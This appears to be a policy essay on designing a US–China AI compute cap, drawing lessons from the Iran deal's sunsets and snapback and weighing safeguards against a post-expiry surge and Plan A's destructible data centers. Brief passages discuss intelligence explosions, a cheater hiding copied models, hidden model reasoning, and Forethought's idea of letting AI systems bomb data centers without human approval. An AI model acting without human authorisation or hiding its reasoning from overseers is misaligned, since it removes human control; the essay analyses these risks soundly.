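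Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, the EU was to lift its remaining nuclear sanctions after eight years, or earlier if the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The United States was to seek legislation ending some of its sanctions at the same point. The agency's finding could therefore only bring relief forward, since the eight-year date applied without it. When the eight years ran out in October 2023, Iran was far over the deal's limits, and both the EU and the United States kept their sanctions despite the deadline.

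### The dispute over the later years

American negotiators judged the limits by Iran's breakout time, here meaning the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, US intelligence put this at two to three months. The limits were meant to keep it at a year or more for at least a decade, to give other countries time to respond.

A compute cap could use a similar standard. Suppose the United States has 80 units of compute and adds 4 a month, China has 20, and a large American data center takes 24 months to build. If the treaty limited China to adding 6.5 units a month, China would need at least 24 months to catch up. China could not ask for the same protection because it is already behind, but it could ask for a limit on how fast the American lead grows.

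The one-year standard would not have lasted. In April 2015, President Obama said that by years 13 to 15 of the deal Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and "breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). The State Department soon tried to walk back Obama's remark (The Times of Israel, *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*). Republican House Speaker John Boehner was among those who cited it as proof that the deal was weak (BTPM, 2015).

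Critics of the Iran nuclear deal mainly argued that Iran could comply for 15 years and still end up closer to a bomb than when it started, with the other parties' consent. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Deal Takes Effect* pointed out that the deal let Iran develop large-scale enrichment after ten years. By then, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, Iran could also use centrifuges up to 17 times as efficient as its old ones. The agreement itself described a gradual move to a "commercial programme for exclusively peaceful purposes".

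Defenders replied that the change would come later than the critics suggested. According to the Arms Control Association's *Section 3*, limits on advanced centrifuges would have kept Iran's enrichment capacity constant for 13 years. Obama said that without a deal, Iran was already a few months from a bomb. He argued that after a decade of inspections, the United States would know far more about the program, and a future president would have the same options he had.

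Obama's last point would be weaker for a compute cap. A president could credibly threaten to bomb Iranian enrichment plants, and the United States did bomb them in 2025. It could not credibly threaten to bomb data centers in China, because China has nuclear weapons.

### Withdrawal and snapback

Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on May 8, 2018, although inspectors had verified that Iran was complying. He cited the sunset clauses, among other objections, according to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*. Iran began breaking the uranium limits in July 2019, more than eleven years before they were due to end in 2031. By September 2025, it had 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to a joint statement by Britain, France and Germany (E3, 2025).

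The deal also contained a snapback clause, which would automatically restore the old UN sanctions if Iran seriously violated its commitments. A government with a complaint first had to go through the deal's dispute process, which could last about 35 days. It could then notify the UN Security Council, and the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue the relief. Vetoing that resolution would bring the old sanctions back, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block them as they normally could with new sanctions.

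The power to use snapback was due to expire with the UN resolution on October 18, 2025. In July, the three European governments offered to extend it once if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. The Europeans and Iran failed to reach an agreement, and the Europeans triggered snapback on August 28. Waiting until late September would have left too little time for the 30-day process.

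On September 19, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief. On September 26, the Council rejected a six-month delay proposed by China and Russia, and the sanctions returned the next day. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that China blamed the American withdrawal for the crisis and questioned whether the Europeans could use snapback at all. Iran's Foreign Ministry maintains that the UN resolution and the old sanctions ended automatically on the original timetable.

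Snapback restored the sanctions on Iran but did not shrink its uranium stockpile. A snapback clause in a compute cap would have the same problem. Suppose the two countries raised their ceilings from 100 to 200 units, and inspectors then found hidden chips in China. The clause could return both ceilings to 100 unless both governments agreed to keep the higher one. But each country would have to switch off up to 100 units of working chips, and the one that had cheated would be less likely to comply.

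Such a clause would also let either government undo the relaxation just by making an accusation, so it should require a finding by inspectors. China would have good reason to insist that a country that has left or broken the treaty cannot trigger snapback. The United States tried to restore the UN sanctions on Iran in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, and most of the Security Council refused to recognize the attempt.

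The Iran deal doesn't show whether staged sunsets are safe. Its most important limits never expired while the deal was working, so nobody knows whether Iran would have expanded its program as fast as the critics feared. The deal also limited only one country's technology, in exchange for sanctions relief from the others, whereas a compute cap would limit both sides.

The Iran nuclear deal offers evidence that a sunset clause can weaken an agreement years before it takes effect. In the deal's third year, Trump objected that its limits would expire, though they had between 5 and 12 years left to run. He had other complaints and might have left anyway. But a president who wanted to leave a compute cap could similarly object that its expiry would allow a Chinese surge in 2035, even though leaving would let that surge begin at once.

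The US withdrawal from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal has not produced a better agreement so far. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) argues that the 2015 deal worked. After American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, an interim agreement in June 2026 allowed 60 days to negotiate new nuclear limits. Talks in early November ended without a breakthrough, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*.

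### Changing the number without a new treaty

Even a well-designed schedule will need correcting, and the two governments may not want to send every correction to the US Senate. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has a procedure called adjustment for making corrections without that step.

Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Any member can then propose a change to the timetable for a chemical that the protocol already controls, and the other members receive the proposal at least six months before they meet. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member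 without ratification, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments have used adjustments mainly to speed up cuts. The original protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. Most changes to a compute cap would probably loosen it, and each one could shift the balance between the United States and China.

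The two-thirds voting rule would not help a treaty between only the United States and China, because both would have to agree. A treaty with more members could require the consent of both powers plus a majority of the other members. That would protect each power from being outvoted, but the other members still could not break a deadlock between the two.

The rest of the procedure could work with two parties. Scher and colleagues would let the compute limits change after their treaty takes effect, and they keep the number of governments that must agree small so that changes can happen quickly. A US–China cap could add yearly expert reviews, and a fixed delay before each new limit takes effect so that both countries have time to prepare.

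The US Senate might object to letting a president and Beijing set the limit wherever they chose. It could instead approve a range as part of the treaty, for example 10^25 to 10^27 operations for a training run. The two governments could then move the limit within that range, but a limit outside it would need another Senate vote.

The two governments could also agree in advance on a formula that would change the limit without a new decision. For example, an expert panel could measure each year how much less compute developers needed for the same result. If they needed only a third as much, the limit would fall from 10^26 operations to about 3.3 × 10^25, unless both governments objected. This would stop better training methods from eroding the cap, and neither country could block the change alone. China might see the formula as a penalty for the efficient methods its developers have relied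 on while short of chips. It would probably accept the formula only if the treaty also gave it a larger share of the total compute.

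## Guarding against a surge in Chinese computing capacity after expiry

Raising a cap in stages delays its end but doesn't prevent it. Americans who worry about the cap ending expect China to then build more computing capacity than the United States. China could not do so at its current rate of chip production, so safeguards against a Chinese surge matter mainly for a cap that ends in the 2030s, after Chinese chip factories have had time to expand.

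The invented example from earlier shows roughly how much each safeguard would help. When the cap ends, the United States has 80 units of compute and can add 4 a month. China has 20 units running and 30 in storage, and can add 9 a month.

| Safeguard | Gap at expiry | Gap closes by | China draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 a month | 6 months |
| Stored chips count toward the cap, so China has none to spare | 60 | 5 a month | 12 months |
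| The same, and a factory limit holds China to 6 units a month | 60 | 2 a month | 30 months |
| Stored chips count, and the United States is ready to add 7 a month | 60 | 2 a month | 30 months |
| Stored chips count, and each country may add only 4 a month | 60 | Nothing | Never, while the limit lasts |
| China returns to 8 units, with none stored | 72 | 5 a month | 14.4 months |

Slowing China's additions or speeding up American ones helps most. Cutting China from 20 units to 8 would remove more than half its working chips, but the United States would gain only 2.4 months beyond what it gains from counting stored chips, because Chinese factories would still produce 9 units a month.

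### Counting stored chips and limiting factories

If a cap covers only running chips, a country can stockpile idle ones. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting broken, surplus and retired chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Their draft also bars owners from destroying chips unsupervised or selling the parts without permission. Under such a rule, China could not store 30 units without switching off or scrapping 30 others.

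At first, this would be more of a nuisance for American companies. They own about seven times as many chips, and under a frozen total they would have to scrap old ones under supervision before installing new ones. China would lose its insurance against an embargo. Stockpiled foreign memory, for example, kept Huawei's production going after American controls took effect.

The count could miss hidden chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and adds that an American project could probably divert a similar share. At today's world total, 0.5 percent is about 85,000 H100-equivalents, too few to decide a race between countries that own millions.

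Uncounted components are a bigger problem. Chinese companies stockpiled enough memory for between 600,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, assuming chips of the same average power as Huawei's 2026 chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore start monitoring at the plants that make memory and processors, and follow each chip until a company installs it.

China might also be unable to prove that an honest count was complete, as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Smugglers have brought in so many chips that the Chinese government may not know where they all are, and Washington would suspect it of hiding them. An amnesty for owners who declared smuggled chips in the first few months would help both governments, though the United States would have to waive its penalties too.

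Counting chips would not stop China from expanding its chip factories. In the example, it could still raise its output from 6 units a month to 9 during the term. Scher and colleagues' draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production to a level that is enough to replace aging chips but not enough to prepare for a race after withdrawal. However, the Council acts by consensus, so China could block a limit once its factories had started to grow. The treaty would therefore have to set the production limit from the start.

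A factory limit would restrict China's domestic chip industry. The United States gets most of its chips from Taiwan, so a fair limit would need inspectors there as well. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of Taiwan accepting nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing would probably object less to a similar arrangement than to Taiwan signing the treaty.

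The limit could fail if phone chip factories switched to making AI chips once the treaty ended. Inspectors can tell the two kinds of chip apart, but they cannot stop the factories from switching. A limit on high-bandwidth memory would be harder to get around, because AI chips need it and phones do not.

China might accept a factory limit in return for a guaranteed right to buy American chips. It would then depend on a supplier that could stop selling on the day the cap expired, so it would probably want the guarantee to outlast the cap.

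### Limiting additions for some years after expiry

A looser limit could stay in force after the cap ended. Suppose that for three years after expiry, neither country could add more than 4 units a month. The gap in the example would stay at 60 units throughout. China would catch up a year after the looser limit ended, which is 48 months after the cap expired, unless the United States had used the time to expand.

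The gap holds steady only if the limit is no higher than the slower country's building rate. If the limit were 6 units a month, the United States could add only 4, and China would catch up in 30 months. A limit that rose each year would make the change more gradual. With 4 units a month in the first year, 6 in the second and no limit afterward, China would catch up after about 31 months.

Which country an equal limit on growth after expiry would restrict more depends on when the cap ends. If it ended today and each country could add 2 million H100-equivalents a year, the United States would give up almost nine-tenths of the about 17 million it gets each year from Nvidia alone. Huawei makes less than 1 million a year, so the limit would not affect it yet. By 2030, in Epoch AI's most optimistic case, Huawei's output could be close to what the United States now gets from Nvidia, and the same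 limit would hold China back about as much as the United States. Beijing would probably welcome equal limits after a cap that ended soon and resist them after one that ended in 2035, while Washington would probably do the opposite.

This safeguard is a second cap, and its expiry raises the same problem as the first cap's. If it applies only after the first cap expires, a country planning a surge could avoid it by withdrawing shortly beforehand, so the treaty should apply the limit after a withdrawal too. It could make an exception for a country that left because inspectors had confirmed a violation by the other side or a threat from an outsider. Even so, a government willing to leave the cap might also ignore the limit that still applied.

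### Keeping inspectors in place and watching for construction

A limit on additions is of little use if nobody can count the additions, and by default the inspectors' rights end with the treaty. The INF Treaty shows that factories can be monitored fairly unobtrusively. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors at former missile plants could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the plants. Similar inspection posts outside memory and chip-packaging plants could help show what each country was adding without exposing how it made its chips.

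Declarations would need to be more frequent than during the cap. Scher and colleagues ask for an updated register of chip clusters at least every 90 days. In the example, China could add 27 units in that time, almost half of the gap. With monthly declarations, it could add only 9 between updates. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. This rule would give some warning too, and could continue after the limits ended.

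Inspection gets harder as the number of chips grows. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is 1 percent of 10 million but only 0.1 percent of 100 million, so inspectors would have to account for a larger share of the total to rule it out. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats this as a reason to limit how much compute the countries build.

Inspections would require China to give up more secrecy than the United States, because China discloses less about its data centers today. Chinese officers would worry that a list of those sites could be used to target them after the treaty ended. In return, Beijing would get a reliable count of the computing capacity the United States adds. That may be its best reason to agree, because on current figures an American surge is more likely than a Chinese one.

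Either country could expel the inspectors just as it began a surge in computing capacity. The expulsion would at least be a warning, and the treaty could release either country from its remaining limits as soon as the other refused an inspection. The United States should also be able to monitor Chinese computing capacity without China's permission. The American think tank IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor compute, and these would keep working after an expulsion.

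Monitoring construction gives earlier warning than counting chips. The treaty could require a review when either country begins building a large data center, expands a memory plant or orders unusual amounts of chipmaking equipment. A review at groundbreaking could happen up to two years before the chips arrive.

The trigger would work better if it were based on the power connected to a single computing site rather than on national electricity supply. A national trigger would go off in China every year, because the country adds far more generating capacity than its AI chips can use. At the ratio of power to computing capacity in Huawei's Horinger data center, 500 megawatts at one site would supply about 240,000 H100-equivalents. For now, American companies would cross a 500-megawatt threshold far more often than Chinese ones, so the United States would have to explain itself more often, which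 China would probably welcome.

A review also needs consequences, or it could achieve as little as the INF Treaty's dispute commission did. A compute cap could let the other country start matching construction as soon as a review began, or bring forward the date by which both must decide on renewal. False alarms would then do harm, because any large power project could prompt the other country to start building.

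### Bringing export controls back automatically

If the United States relaxed its export controls as part of a deal, it could reimpose them on the day the cap ended. Suppose 3 of the 9 units China adds each month depended on imported chips or parts. Cutting off those imports would leave China adding 6 a month. Counting stored chips, it would then need 30 months to catch up instead of 12.

Restoring export controls at expiry would work better for chips than for the machines that make them. Chips last only a few years, but chipmaking equipment can produce new ones for much longer, and the controls cannot retrieve equipment already sold, just as the snapback of sanctions did not remove Iran's uranium. Scher and colleagues would therefore presume approval for chip sales between members but require the Council's consensus for each equipment sale. The Council would consider, among other things,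 the risk that the buyer will leave the treaty.

The United States also could not do this alone, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines. The Netherlands would have to restore its controls on the same day. China would also know the date in advance, and could buy spare parts, memory and older machines throughout the last year unless the treaty counted those as well.

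Beijing would object that the rule punished it for an expiry it might not have caused, since China would lose its imports even if Washington was the one that refused to renew the cap. Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably already made cooperation less likely, and would either enforce them properly or repeal them. IFP wants Congress to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, partly to extend the American lead and gain leverage. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that any relaxation would be brief.

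Joint control over sales might be easier for China to accept. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two governments would tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both would take part in the audits. If those audits outlasted the cap, each country would see the other's purchases as they happened. But the United States would have to show China where American chips were going, which American law does not currently require.

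### Keeping permits, power and factories ready

Washington can also prepare to build faster itself, the only safeguard that does not depend on Chinese consent. Stored warheads gave the United States and Russia a similar reserve under New START. In the example, China would catch up after 30 months instead of 12 if the United States built 7 units a month, and would never catch up if the United States built 9.

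Electricity is the cheapest part to prepare in advance. Connecting a new power plant to the American grid can take as long as a five-year cap, and a plant built early can sell its power to other customers until data centers need it. Companies could also get permits and put up empty buildings. China already has spare power and quick permits, so it would gain little from the same right to prepare.

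Chip factories are much harder to keep ready. Suppose a cap froze American computing power at about 12 million H100-equivalents and owners replaced their chips every four years. They would buy 3 million a year, less than a fifth of what the United States now gets from Nvidia, so manufacturers would probably close production lines. To keep them open, the government would have to pay for idle capacity or buy chips it could not use. Congress might lose interest in paying for a surge that was several years away.

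Readiness also conflicts with a limit on factories, because the United States could hardly ask China to stop expanding its plants while paying to keep spare American ones. Readiness would also make expiry more dangerous for both countries, because each could expand sooner, leaving the other less time to respond.

China would have good reason to see these preparations as a threat. If the United States got ready to add 12 units a month, its lead of 60 units would grow by 3 a month after expiry. A treaty could let each side keep reserve sites with buildings and power if it declared them and let inspectors confirm that they held no chips. China would then know where an American surge would begin, but China would still start with a quarter of the compute.

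### Plan A's return to the old balance

Plan A guards against a surge by making most compute built after the deal easy to destroy. The two countries would keep building data centers, but each would put its new ones where the other could reach them. The American ones would be in Mongolia, next to China, and the Chinese ones in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the rival government.

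Each country would keep a reserve of chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a July 2026 critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the planned shares as 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. If the deal collapsed, the two countries would destroy the newer data centers and start again from these reserves. The reserves would have the opposite purpose from the Chinese stockpile in the example, since both sides would have agreed to them in advance.

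*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains why the sites should be close to the rival. If American data centers were far from China, the two countries might fight over them, the Americans might defend them successfully, or China might decide that an attack was not worth it. In Mongolia, the Americans could not defend the data centers, so they would destroy their own machines to keep China from capturing them. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles hitting data centers in northern Virginia.

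Friedman doubts that such exposed sites would keep the peace. Nuclear forces deter an attack because enough of them survive to strike back. Data centers in Canada and Mongolia would not survive, so in a crisis each government might feel it had to act before the other did, and a false alarm could set off the destruction. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refused, another country would probably accept in return for money or for the influence over AI that a host would have because it could also seize the data centers.

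The coded messages would avoid some of these problems, but the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls on chips that could withstand secret tampering by a capable government. They saw no significant progress in the following year.

### How fast a race could be after a collapse

Plan A pauses most software progress from about 2030 but lets the number of chips grow. Forethought compares the compute built under the plan to dry tinder stacked in a city with a fire outside. By Forethought's reading of the project's figures, total compute would be about 100 times larger by 2033 and another 100 times larger by 2040.

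The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce better systems at an accelerating pace. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times faster. Forethought applies that estimate twice for 2033 and four times for 2040:

2033: 5² = 25 times faster

2040: 5⁴ = 625 times faster, or about 600

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Software could make it even faster. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods and the participating governments ban those they judge too dangerous, so a cheater could adopt all the banned methods at once.

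These estimates are probably too high. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some experiments take a fixed amount of time, however many chips are available. In Kokotajlo's own, less extreme illustration, countries that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away in 2033. But even a month is much shorter than the two years it takes to build a large data center, so a country that had fallen behind could not catch up by building more.

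How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a deal. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, Plan A could make things much worse.

### Whether anyone would carry out the destruction

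Forethought sees three ways the threat of destruction could fail. Inspectors might need several days to detect cheating, by which time the cheater could have finished or copied its best models to a safe place. The cheater might defend its data centers or disable the switches in its chips. Or the other government might choose not to act, which worries Forethought most.

In Plan A, the expectation of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would also discourage a government from punishing a cheater. Suppose the United States secretly began an intelligence explosion in 2040. If China destroyed the American data centers, it would expect to lose its own. Under the plan's figures, China would have 20 percent of the world's compute that year and the United States 35 percent. Once both countries' data centers were destroyed, each would fall back on its stored chips, and China would drop from more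 than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The United States would also have a head start from any models it had copied.

The two countries would have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, as well as data centers, or a cheater could soon replace what it had lost. By then, those industries might make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying whole industries.

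Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying compute would be enormous and wants it to be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says a government should destroy compute only to prevent something worse, and should handle smaller disputes with tariffs and ordinary diplomacy. He also concedes that if an American president decided superintelligence was safe, other countries that were unsure might not act. He argues that they would then have judged the risk acceptable after several years of slower, more open development, which he considers better than the present race.

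His reply holds only if governments judge the danger correctly, and he says poor decisions by regulators are his greatest concern. It also does not solve the problem of time, because if a government took several days to decide, a two-week intelligence explosion might already be half over.

Forethought suggests removing the delay by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centers without human approval once they detect a violation. This would be hard to reconcile with the wish Trump and Xi expressed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any major military action. A false alarm could also destroy much of both economies before anyone checked it.

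Forethought also worries that China could plausibly end up dominant if Plan A collapsed. The plan would narrow the American lead in compute and publish the algorithms behind American models. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be in a much stronger position than it is today. Even if both sides carried out the destruction, China would keep the algorithms and probably its improved chip technology, and it has the larger industrial base. Forethought still expects Plan A to reduce the danger from AI more than it increases the danger of Chinese dominance.

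"We're not giving up our compute lead," Kokotajlo says of the United States. In his view, publishing the algorithms is a real concession to China, and locking in the American compute advantage is a concession to the United States. But that advantage would shrink from about sevenfold today to less than twofold in 2040. Kokotajlo has no firm view on the right ratio and would leave it to the negotiators.

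### Freezing hardware instead

Forethought leans toward the opposite approach, in which governments would ban new data centers and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, both countries would have to build before they could race at full speed. This approach combines two of the earlier safeguards, a cap on national totals and a limit on factories. In the example, if the freeze kept China's output at 6 units a month, China would need 30 months to catch up.

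Slow software progress has its own risks. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that write out their reasoning in readable words, but having less would give them more reason to use smaller, more efficient models whose reasoning is hidden. Better software is also easier to steal than chips, so secret projects would benefit from it.

Forethought would still start with the hardware freeze because it is easier to reverse. Governments that found it too strict could allow more chips later. If they built first and then found that they could not reliably detect cheating, they would have to destroy expensive factories and data centers.

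Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. But he thinks software is harder to reverse, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also wants spare compute for safety. If the safest way to train a model needed ten times as many chips, a country that was still adding chips could have enough within a year or two, while one that had frozen its computing capacity would have to slow down by a factor of ten.

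The hardware freeze looks better for preventing a surge after expiry. It limits what either country can switch on when the treaty ends, and it does not depend on a leader's willingness to destroy his own country's data centers. American suppliers bear the main cost.

### Chinese objections and reciprocal terms

Any account of China's objections has to rely on its interests and its behavior in other negotiations. The most serious objection would be that these safeguards could make a temporary disadvantage permanent. In the example, China would catch up in 30 months if it added 6 units a month without any treaty. After a five-year freeze and a three-year limit on additions, it would need another year even with its larger factories, so it would catch up nine years after signing. Washington could ask for another extension before then.

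Whether Beijing would accept safeguards against a surge depends partly on whether its leaders expect to catch up with the United States. Kokotajlo thinks they probably believe that time is on their side, in which case the safeguards would remove the chance to catch up that they are waiting for. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives reasons for their confidence: China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and its AI models are only months behind. If Chinese leaders came to believe that they could not catch up, they would lose little from a ban on surges and would want one that also applied to the United States.

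The essay suggests that Plan A's data centers would also worry Beijing, because Chinese leaders might not trust an unstable American president with the power to destroy their compute. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no similar signal exists for dangerous AI research, and the experts who would have to identify it often disagree. A president could therefore order the destruction for some other reason and cite AI safety.

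Each safeguard has a version that would bind both countries or give China something in return.

| Safeguard | Likely Chinese objection | Reciprocal version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting stored chips | China loses its insurance against an embargo | Each country keeps an inspected reserve of the same size |
| Limiting additions | The American lead never shrinks | China may add slightly more each month |
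| Continued inspections | They reveal more about China than about the United States | Both accept the same number of visits and lose them together |
| Returning export controls | China pays even if Washington ends the cap | Controls return only after a confirmed Chinese surge; Chinese mineral controls return after an American one |
| Keeping capacity ready | It prepares an American surge | Both declare reserve sites and leave them without chips |
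| Restoring the old balance | A collapse costs China most | China's stored share grows while it complies |

Unequal additions may be the most useful of these. If the United States could add 4 units a month after expiry and China 5, the gap of 60 units would close in five years. Both countries would know in advance when China would catch up, and the United States would have five years to adjust instead of the one it would have under an unrestricted surge. The Senate might resist a treaty that scheduled the end of the American lead, even though in this example the lead would end sooner without these limits.

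A growing reserve would give China more reason to stay in an arrangement like Plan A. If China started with 8 units of stored chips and gained 4 for each year of compliance, it would have 28 after five years, compared with 80 for the United States. If the arrangement then collapsed, China would catch up with the United States in 10.4 months instead of 14.4. After ten years, China would have 48 units and need only 6.4 months. Washington would therefore probably accept a growing reserve only with a limit on Chinese factories.
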